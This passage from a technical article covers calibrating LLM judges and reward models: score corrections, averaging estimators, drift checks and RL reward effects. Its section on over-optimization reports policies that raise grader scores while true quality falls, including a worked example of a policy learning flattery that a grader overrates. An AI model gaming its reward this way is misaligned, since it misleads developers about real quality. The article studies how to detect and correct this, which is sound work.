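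The main experiments used RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which changes the gradient, so the theorem doesn't cover GRPO directly, though Razin and colleagues also report GRPO experiments that support their conclusions. The result doesn't apply to best-of-n, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

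High reward variance alone doesn't ensure that training improves the true reward. One publicly available reward model had the highest variance for every policy that Razin and colleagues tested, and training with it produced the largest gains in its own score. But the model was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise correspondingly.

### Where slope and offset still matter

Compression matters under any algorithm when the reward combines several scores. Suppose a developer adds a helpfulness score with a calibration slope of 2 to a safety score with a slope of 1. Each point of the helpfulness score represents two points of human rating, but it counts the same in the sum as a point of the safety score, which represents only one. The policy will therefore give up almost two points of human-rated helpfulness to gain one point of human-rated safety. Normalizing the total within each group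 doesn't fix this, because the two scores have already been added in the wrong proportion.

The offset also matters if scores are multiplied together. In the reward Han and colleagues used, raising every plan score by 0.2 adds 0.2 × uplift inside the second term, which shifts the emphasis from the plan's quality to its usefulness.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions Can Improve LLMs*, describe a similar problem in programming contests, where a program's reward is its average score over many test cases. A test case with scores that span thousands of points can outweigh one with scores that span tens, even if the second better separates good programs from bad ones. To correct for this, they ranked the programs within each test case before averaging, and gave extra reward to the best one. Models trained this way also improved on other programming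 benchmarks, while models trained on raw scores didn't consistently improve on them. The extra reward for the best program may account for some of the difference.

Chambon and colleagues trained models to write fast code, then tested how much their results depended on timing conditions. They varied an affine correction (a multiplication plus a constant) applied to the stored running times of human-written programs, which served as the standard of comparison when evaluating the finished models. The ranking of the trained models stayed mostly the same, so the evaluation was robust to a faster or slower test machine. Because the correction didn't change any reward during training, the experiment provides no evidence on whether training is robust to compressed scores.

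Another of their experiments did compress part of the reward. Wrong programs always received −1, while correct ones received a reward within one of three ranges, with faster programs receiving more. The table shows how often the trained 7-billion-parameter model met each standard on its first attempt.

| Reward range for correct programs | Correct | Correct and in the fastest 50% of human programs | Correct and in the fastest 30% |
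|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 47.6% | 24.3% | 12.7% |
| 0.33 to 1 | 47.1% | 21.9% | 10.7% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 46.4% | 21.4% | 10.4% |

Compressing the speed reward made the programs slower and no more likely to be correct. A difference of more than about 2 points in the middle column is unlikely to be due to chance, given the study's estimate of variation between training runs.

For example, if a group of three programs has one that is wrong, one that is correct but slow, and one that is correct and fast, the widest range gives them rewards of −1, 0 and 1. The slow program's reward is the group average, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. With the narrowest range, the rewards are −1, 0.5 and 1. The slow program's reward is then above average, so training makes it more likely.

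In the same study, Chambon and colleagues found that pass-or-fail rewards for speed worked better than continuous ones, which they attribute to noise in the timings. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite with their stronger judge. Finer scores reduce ties but also let more measurement error into the reward, so the better format depends on the size of the error. Pass-or-fail rewards also led to ties in the Chambon study, where 40 to 50 percent of groups initially had identical rewards, so the researchers generated more programs per problem.

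The offset matters again when a threshold turns scores into verdicts. The most severe judge configuration in Lyu and Thompson's data accepted only 3 percent of responses. If a developer used its verdicts as rewards and each answer passed independently, 78 percent of groups of eight would contain no accepted answer and give the policy no training signal. People accepted 61 percent of the same responses, and at that rate only about 2 percent of groups would have identical verdicts.

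Differences in slope between prompts affect which prompts the policy learns most from. Suppose a grader's scores are twice as compressed on code as on essays, but equally accurate on both. With a single KL coefficient, human ratings will improve half as much on code as on essays. Dividing scores by the standard deviation within each prompt's group of answers removes this imbalance, but it also gives prompts whose answers are almost equally good as much influence as prompts whose answers differ widely in quality.

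If scores flatten at the top of the scale, the problem gets worse as the policy improves. Early in training, most answers fall in the range where the grader still distinguishes good from mediocre. Later, they cluster near the maximum, and the score stops rising even if people would still see improvement. A developer could mistake this plateau for the limit of what the policy can learn.

### When the policy exploits the grader

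Raising a grader's score for long enough can make the answers worse. In 2022, Leo Gao, Jacob Hilton and John Schulman used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As policies trained against the imitations, the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the imitations' scores kept rising. Researchers call this over-optimization. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward with the formula

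gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants specific to this formula. For graders A, B and C, the human gain was simply proportional to d, which is the same formula with β equal to zero. The β term measures how quickly the relationship between the score and the gold reward breaks down.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the pattern has been consistent across training methods and model sizes. It even appears in methods such as direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model.

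*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that training on rubric-based rewards can raise the training grader's score while the gold score falls. In a medical training run, the gold score, measured on a separate benchmark, peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score rose to 72 percent. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. Those figures imply that after the peak, the grader's score rose by about 12 points and the gold score fell by about 3. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

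The decline doesn't always appear. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found none when picking the best of up to 256 answers, and no clear decline in an early pilot of reinforcement learning. The gold scores in all these studies come from other models, so they may miss faults that people would notice.

### Why the slope stops predicting the gain

If a grader has a calibration slope of 0.6 and training raises its average score by one point, the average human rating should rise by 0.6. This holds for the ideal KL-penalized policy as long as the relationship between scores and human ratings is a straight line. That policy changes an answer's probability only according to its score, so answers with the same score keep the same relative proportions as in the starting model, and their average human rating doesn't change. Training then has the same effect as selecting a sample by score, which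 doesn't bias the calibration slope.

The straight line may not hold at the scores that training reaches, however. If training raises the average score by three standard deviations, the typical new answer is one the starting model would rarely have written. A random sample of 400 of the starting model's outputs would contain an average of about 0.5 answers that good, so applying the slope from that sample to the new answers is almost pure extrapolation. Shapira and colleagues show that under strong optimization, a few rare answers with extremely high scores can even reverse the direction in which a behavior changes.

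Real training also does more than reweight answers by score. A policy that earns a high reward for a confident tone may adopt that tone everywhere, including in wrong answers. The mix of answers at each score then changes, so people may rate an answer scored 4 after training lower than one scored 4 before it.

### Measuring the slope again during training

A developer can detect this by collecting human ratings at several checkpoints (saved versions of the policy). Each checkpoint answers the same prompts, none of which were used in training. The raters see answers from all checkpoints in random order, without knowing which checkpoint wrote each one, so a change in their standards during the session doesn't look like a change in the policy. The developer then compares the offset and calibration slope at each checkpoint, along with the realized share, which is the rise in human ratings divided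 by the rise in scores.

The slope alone isn't enough. Suppose grader C overrates answers with a flattering opening by 0.8 points, and people don't care about the opening. None of the model's answers have one at the start of training, half do midway through, and all do by the end. Over the same period, real improvements raise both the grader's scores and human ratings by 0.4 points.

| | Start | Middle | End |
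|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a flattering opening | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Mean score | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Mean human rating | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Offset | 0 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Calibration slope | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Realized share since previous checkpoint | | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Midway through training, the flattery adds variation to the scores that is unrelated to human ratings, and the slope drops. By the end, every answer has the same 0.8-point bonus, so the slope returns to one. A developer who tested only the final checkpoint's slope would conclude that the grader's reported gain was accurate, when two-thirds of it came from flattery. Combining outputs from all three checkpoints in one regression would also obscure when the problem began.

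The offset is easier to measure than the slope. With 400 rated answers from each of two checkpoints and grader C's usual scatter of 0.8 points, the change in offset has a standard error of about 0.06. The change in slope has a standard error of about 0.09, or more if the policy's answers have become more alike. A rising offset can therefore reveal exploitation before the slope does, and it is the only sign left once every answer shows the exploited habit.

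Collecting human ratings at every checkpoint would be expensive, so a developer can use a second grader to decide when to collect them, as long as the policy isn't also training on that grader's scores. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* averaged two separate reward models for its gold score and checked the results with an LLM judge. If the training score keeps rising while the second grader's score levels off, the developer should collect human ratings. But if both graders overrate flattery in the same way, their scores will rise together.

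## Recalibrating scores and keeping them calibrated

A developer who has human ratings for some outputs can use them to correct the grader's scores on the rest. The best correction depends on whether the developer wants accurate single scores, a human-like spread of scores, an unbiased average over many outputs, or a better training reward. A correction that helps with one of these goals can make the scores worse for another.

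### Three straight-line corrections

The simplest correction multiplies every score by one constant and adds another. Grader A's scores had a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the human ratings had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the two had a correlation of 0.6. A developer could correct these scores with any of three lines:

- fitted calibration line: 1.2 × score − 1.08
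- line that matches the human mean and standard deviation: 2 × score − 3.8
- inverted response line: 3.33 × score − 8.33

The standard deviation of the human ratings is twice that of the grader's scores. The three multipliers are this ratio times the correlation of 0.6 (1.2), the ratio itself (2), and the ratio divided by the correlation (about 3.3). If the correlation were perfect, all three would equal 2 and the lines would coincide.

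| | SD of scores | Mean squared error | Share scoring 4 or more | Apparent gap between systems one point apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.50 | 0.81 | 12% | 0.30 |
| Fitted calibration line | 0.60 | 0.64 | 5% | 0.36 |
| Matched mean and SD | 1.00 | 0.80 | 16% | 0.60 |
| Inverted response line | 1.67 | 1.78 | 27% | 1.00 |

The shares are calculated assuming normal distributions. The calculation for the last column assumes that the human ratings contain no rater error and that the grader's errors are unrelated to which system wrote the output.

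None of the lines changes the ranking, so the correlation stays at 0.6. The fitted line gives the most accurate individual scores, with a squared error of 0.64. Restoring the human range raises the error to 0.80, and inverting the response line raises it to 1.78. Inversion also turns a score of 4.4 into 6.3 on a five-point scale.

Matching the mean and standard deviation reproduces the human pass rate of 16 percent, but many of the outputs it passes are ones the human raters failed. About 17 percent of its pass-or-fail verdicts differ from the human ones, compared with 15 percent for the fitted line. Most of the fitted line's errors are good outputs that it fails.

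The inverted line is useful for comparing systems. Lee and Chen's outcome-calibrated regression is a general version of it that requires a response slope of one and an intercept of zero. With a single score as input, only the inverted line meets both constraints. With several inputs, such as scores from different graders, the method finds the combination with the smallest squared error that meets them.

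Rater error flattens the response slope, which makes this method overcorrect. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.61, a true one-point gap between systems would appear as 1.64 points after correction. Inverting the noise-corrected response slope avoids this.

With few human ratings, it can be better to correct only the offset. Each constant that a developer estimates from n ratings increases the expected squared error by roughly the residual variance divided by n. For grader A, the expected squared error is about 0.64 + 1.28/n with a fitted line and 0.65 + 0.65/n with an offset correction, so the line is better only with more than about 63 ratings. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) fitted a separate line for each rubric and found no statistically significant benefit from rescaling with fewer than about 40 human-rated items.

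A Bayesian fit can stabilize the line by starting from a prior expectation. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* centers its priors on an intercept of zero and a slope of one, so with very little data the corrected scores stay close to the originals. But its slope prior has a standard deviation of 2. Grader A's slope has a standard error of about 0.3 with only 30 ratings, so a prior that wide would hardly change it.

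### Curves and human-like distributions

A straight line can't correct a grader whose scores flatten only near the top of the scale. Isotonic regression instead fits a step function that never decreases. Suppose a developer has equal numbers of outputs at scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8, and people rate them 4.0, 5.5, 5.1 and 7.0 on average. Because the average rating falls between scores 6 and 7, the method pools those two groups and gives both a corrected score of 5.3. It never reverses a ranking, but it can create ties, and in a small sample it may fit steps to chance variation.

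*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) fits a separate step function for each judge and dataset before combining the judges' scores. This makes sense if each judge distorts the scale differently, but each step function needs its own human ratings.

Equipercentile matching converts each score to the human rating with the same percentile rank. If 90 percent of a grader's scores are below 7.5 and 90 percent of human ratings are below 9, a 7.5 becomes a 9. When both distributions are normal, this is the same as matching the mean and standard deviation, and it reduces accuracy just as much. The method doesn't use the pairing between scores and ratings, so even a random grader's scores would end up with the same distribution as the human ratings.

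*Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) adapts the method to scores that arrive one at a time, using running estimates of the percentiles. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) first uses a regression to predict the human score from a judge's scores on several traits, then stretches the predictions to match the human distribution and rounds them. The regression can improve the ranking, but the stretching tends to lose some of the accuracy the regression gained.

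### Models that use more than the score

Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, predict a probability for each possible rating. Their model, Bridge, assumes that each output has a hidden human score Z and that the rating people give depends on where Z falls among a series of cutoffs. The judge has a hidden score too:

judge's hidden score = β × Z + γ × features

The features are things that might affect judges and people differently, such as an answer's length. To fit the model, a developer first obtains the probability that the judge gives each rating, either from the judge's token probabilities or by running the judge many times (50 in the experiments with sampling). These probabilities determine the judge's hidden score. The developer then predicts human ratings from that score with an ordered logistic regression. Because human ratings are the outcome,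 the estimated slope, 1/β, is a calibration slope in log-odds.

Polo and colleagues tested six judges with 20 to 320 human labels and no features. Bridge beat the judges' raw probabilities on accuracy, calibration and cross-entropy, which penalizes giving a low probability to the rating people chose. Ordinary logistic regression on the judges' probabilities also beat the raw probabilities, but Bridge outperformed it on BigGen Bench, a set of answers rated on a five-point scale. The main risk is that Bridge's assumptions are wrong, for example because it omits a feature that matters.

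Predicted probabilities of passing can also recover the pass rate without stretching any scores. When the fitted line corrects grader A's scores, outputs with a corrected score of 3.6 have human ratings that scatter around 3.6 with a standard deviation of 0.8, so about 31 percent of them are rated 4 or higher and pass. Averaging the probability of passing over all outputs gives 16 percent, which matches the human pass rate, and each output keeps its most accurate single score.

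In *Quantitative LLM Judges*, Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025) predict the human score from the judge's score and its written explanation. They convert the explanation into a list of numbers (an embedding) and fit a regularized regression to the embedding and the score together. With 859 human scores for summaries on a seven-point scale, this cut the mean squared error of the Prometheus judge from 6.35 to 2.63. Even with about 86 human scores, the regression had a lower error than the uncorrected judge.

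Most of that gain probably came from fixing the scale, since the correlation with the human scores rose only from 0.317 to 0.323. If the regression was well calibrated, the human scores had a variance of about 2.9, and a straight line fitted to the original scores would have given an error of about 2.64. On a second dataset, of chatbot answers, the explanation seems to have added information. The correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.30, and the error was 1.43, compared with about 1.51 for a straight line alone.

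This method can change the ranking, sometimes for the worse, because the explanation affects the result. Kendall's tau, a measure of rank agreement, fell from 0.272 to 0.214 on the summaries. Fine-tuning the judge on the same data gave a higher tau (0.285) but a larger squared error (3.62). *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (2026), the published version, reports consistent improvement only on the measures each regression optimizes.

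### A trial on held-out essays

Sunkavalli tried three corrections on the Brazilian essays, fitting each one on 100 human-marked "anchor" essays and testing it on 400 others. The errors in the table are root mean squared errors on the 1,000-point scale, averaged over 12 judges and 200 random splits. The last two columns show the verdicts of one severe judge, Nova Lite, at a pass mark of 600. Sunkavalli added this exploratory trial after registering the main study.

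| Correction | Error | Essays failed that people passed | Essays passed that people failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile | 178 | 14% | 14% |

The offset correction accounted for most of the reduction in error. It needed few anchors, with 10 reducing the error to 167 and 30 reducing it to 162. The difference between the offset and linear corrections was too small to distinguish from chance.

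Restoring the range can explain the poor result of equipercentile matching without the overfitting that Sunkavalli blames. The human marks had a standard deviation of about 180, and the judges' correlation with them averaged about 0.515. The best-fitting line should therefore leave an error of 180 × √(1 − 0.515²), or about 154, while matching the human spread should leave 180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.515)), or about 177. Both are within a point of what Sunkavalli measured. Giving every essay the average human mark would have produced an error of 180, so matching the human distribution removed nearly all the judges' advantage over a constant score.

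The offset and linear corrections still misclassified 26 percent of essays at the pass mark, and they passed 6 percentage points more essays than people did. Equipercentile matching passed the same share of essays as people did, because false passes and false fails were equally common, but it misclassified 28 percent. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted, even after calibration.

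### Estimating averages

A developer who only needs the average quality of a system's outputs doesn't have to correct each score. An estimator can combine a few human ratings with many grader scores:

estimated average = mean human rating in the rated sample + λ × (mean score of the unrated outputs − mean score of the rated ones)

The second term adjusts for cases where the rated sample happens to contain weaker outputs than the rest. Setting λ to zero ignores the grader, and setting it to one gives prediction-powered inference, which subtracts the offset from the grader's average. With a random sample and a fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased at any value of λ, so a poor choice only reduces precision.

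Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the best λ for pass-or-fail verdicts is the calibration slope times the share of outputs without human ratings. For ratings on a scale, this λ is also best if the relationship between the grader's scores and human ratings is a straight line. Otherwise, a curve works better.

With 100 human ratings and 10,000 other scores from grader A, the estimated average has a standard error of about 0.08, compared with 0.10 from the human ratings alone. That is as precise as using 156 human ratings. More scores from the same grader would hardly help, because the variance can't fall below 1 − r² times its value with human ratings alone.

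Setting λ to one works almost as well for grader A, whose calibration slope is 1.2. But for a grader with a slope below 0.5, setting λ to one gives a less precise average than using the human ratings alone, even with unlimited grader scores. The two versions of Jev had estimated slopes of 0.47 and 0.48 on the learner essays, so plain prediction-powered inference, which sets λ to one, would have been slightly less precise there than the human ratings alone.

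The Rogan-Gladen estimator, which comes from medical testing, uses the response slope instead. For a judge that gives pass-or-fail verdicts, the formula is

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate − false pass rate) / (true positive rate − false pass rate)

The true positive rate is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and the false pass rate is the share of bad outputs that it passes. The estimator's denominator is the true positive rate minus the false pass rate, which is the slope from regressing the judge's verdicts on the human ones. The estimator therefore inverts the response line, and a low slope magnifies small errors in the numerator.

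Chen and colleagues compared these methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots, with 10 percent of the votes available as human labels. The most efficient methods gave 90 percent confidence intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide, and plain prediction-powered inference gave intervals 0.35 to 0.44 wide. Rogan-Gladen gave intervals 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which are nearly useless for a win rate because it can only fall between 0 and 1. Each comparison had only about 41 to 49 labeled votes, but those alone would have given intervals roughly 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so on this evidence the judges saved no human effort.

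In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) defend Rogan-Gladen for cases where the share of good answers differs between the human-rated sample and the new answers. A judge that passes 90 percent of good answers and 30 percent of bad ones will pass 75 percent of a rated sample in which 75 percent of answers are good, so its offset is zero. If only half of the new answers are good, it passes 60 percent of them, and subtracting an offset of zero leaves the estimate at 60 percent. Rogan-Gladen gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), the correct 50 percent.

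This correction works only if the judge treats good answers the same way in both sets, and likewise for bad answers. It is worth using only if the judge is accurate enough. Lee and colleagues derive a condition that the judge must meet before the corrected estimate can be more precise than human labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right at least 85 percent of the time to meet it. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbot answers, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

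*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as judges of feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges accepted over 96 percent of valid feedback but rejected less than 25 percent of invalid feedback. At those rates, the response slope is about 0.2, so if two models differed by 10 points in their share of valid feedback, a judge's acceptance rates for them would differ by about 2 points.

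Jain and colleagues estimated each judge's error rates from five models with human-labeled feedback, then used those rates to predict the share of valid feedback for other models. The predictions were off by at most 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the best voting rule among 14 judges. The method assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it assesses. Only six models had human labels to check this against, and their true shares of valid feedback were all between 86.5 and 95.4 percent.

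### Changing the grader itself

Correcting the final scores cannot recover distinctions that the grader never made, so a developer may do better by changing how the grader scores. In *AffectOmni*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed a judge four answers to the same prompt together and asked it to compare them before scoring each from 1 to 10, because scores given separately tended to cluster and did little to separate good reasoning from bad during training. Their trained model answered 71.9 percent of questions correctly on a test of understanding emotion and intent, against 69.2 percent for the best earlier open model, but it also used two new rewards, so the scoring change may not explain the whole gain.

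Scores from such comparisons depend on the other answers in the group. An answer that scores 7 on one prompt may be worse than an answer that scores 5 on another, so these scores are better suited to training than to reporting. Asking for differentiated scores can also lead to random score differences between equally good answers.

Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether judges favor particular numbers. Models scored the coherence of summaries on five-point scales numbered 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 or 3–7. On the 2–6 scale, two Llama models gave mostly 4s, while two small Qwen models gave mostly 2s. Changing the numbers also changed how well the models' rankings of the summaries matched human ratings. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rank correlation was 0.47 on the 1–5 scale and 0.31 on the 2–6 scale.

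Contrastive decoding reduces this bias by subtracting a multiple of a smaller related model's log-probability for each score from the main model's. This partly cancels the preferences both models share. Averaged over the four scales, the correlation for Qwen2.5-14B rose from 0.392 to 0.438. On the 1–5 scale, the correlation was already 0.468 without contrastive decoding and rose only to 0.470 with it, so using that scale is a simpler fix. The method requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

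Adding human-rated examples to the prompt has had mixed results. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, it worked better than using the same items to fit a line. Polo and colleagues found that it did poorly compared with their statistical corrections. Both approaches use the same human ratings, so a developer can compare them on held-out outputs.

Scoring each trait in a separate call can make the trait scores more distinct. When a judge scores several traits at once, a good or bad overall impression may affect all of them. Sunkavalli had six judges score each trait separately, which cut the correlation that remained between trait scores after accounting for essay quality from 0.31 to 0.16. Any change of this kind creates a new grader, so the old calibration line no longer applies.

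### Corrections that affect training

Some of these corrections make no difference to reinforcement learning. GRPO's full normalization, for example, cancels any straight-line correction with a positive slope, even if each prompt has its own line.

A curved correction still affects training after normalization because it changes the relative gaps between answers. For example, if equipercentile matching converts three answers' scores from 5, 6 and 9 to 4, 7 and 8, the middle answer moves from below the group average to above it, so training makes it more likely instead of less. Isotonic regression can also create ties that leave a group with no training signal.

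Corrections that use information besides the score, such as an answer's length or the judge's explanation, can change the ranking of answers and therefore what the policy learns, whichever training algorithm the developer uses. Straight-line corrections still matter if the developer makes them before combining several scores or applying a pass mark.

### Keeping the scores calibrated

A developer has to test a correction on human ratings that weren't used to fit it. A fitted line always has an offset of zero and a calibration slope of one on its own data, even if the grader's scores are random. All answers to the same prompt should stay together in either the fitting data or the test data, since their errors are related. If human ratings are scarce, the developer can divide the prompts into five parts, fit the line on four, test it on the fifth, and rotate so that each part is tested once.

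The next step is to check the offset and slope for each type of prompt, because a calibration for one type often doesn't transfer to another. Sunkavalli compared the judges' severity on the Brazilian and English essays and found changes ranging from −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of the human marks, depending on the judge. But splitting the data makes each estimate less precise. For grader A, the offset has a standard error of 0.08 when estimated from 100 ratings, but 0.18 for each type when those ratings are split evenly among five types. A hierarchical model is a reasonable compromise because it pulls each type's line toward the overall line when data are scarce.

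The grader itself can also change. All five model updates that Sunkavalli studied shifted the average mark:

| Update | Change in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school had switched its grader from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its students' marks would have fallen by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations, with no change in their writing. Calibrating each version separately on 100 human-marked essays removed this false decline on average, though a single calibration could still be off by about 13 points either way.

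A developer can catch these shifts by keeping a fixed set of anchor outputs, storing their scores, and rescoring the outputs on a schedule and after every update. Pinning a dated version of the model, where the provider offers one, prevents some unexpected changes. The old scores should be stored because the old version may become unavailable, as one of Sunkavalli's judges did during the study.

The test is whether the average change in the anchors' scores differs from zero. Comparing each anchor with itself removes differences in quality between outputs, so small sets can work. With 20 anchors, the test caught four of the five shifts at least 86 percent of the time. The 19-point shift needed about 100. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift, the number of anchors is roughly

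n = 7.85 × (SD of the changes / shift)²

If the changes in individual scores have a standard deviation of 75 points, detecting a 40-point shift takes about 28 anchors.

Detecting a shift requires no human ratings, but correcting it does, so it helps if people have already rated the anchors. A test of the average change would miss an update that compresses the scores around the same mean. Comparing the spread of the old and new scores can reveal the compression, especially if the anchors cover the whole range of quality. Re-estimating the calibration slope takes far more than 20 anchors, because with only 20 and grader A's scatter, the slope would have a standard error of about 0.36.

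Fixed anchors can reveal changes in the grader, but not changes in the outputs it scores. If users start asking different questions, or a policy in training starts producing a new kind of output, the anchors' scores stay the same while the calibration line becomes outdated. So the developer also needs to have people rate a new random sample of current outputs from time to time, and refit the line if its offset or slope has changed.
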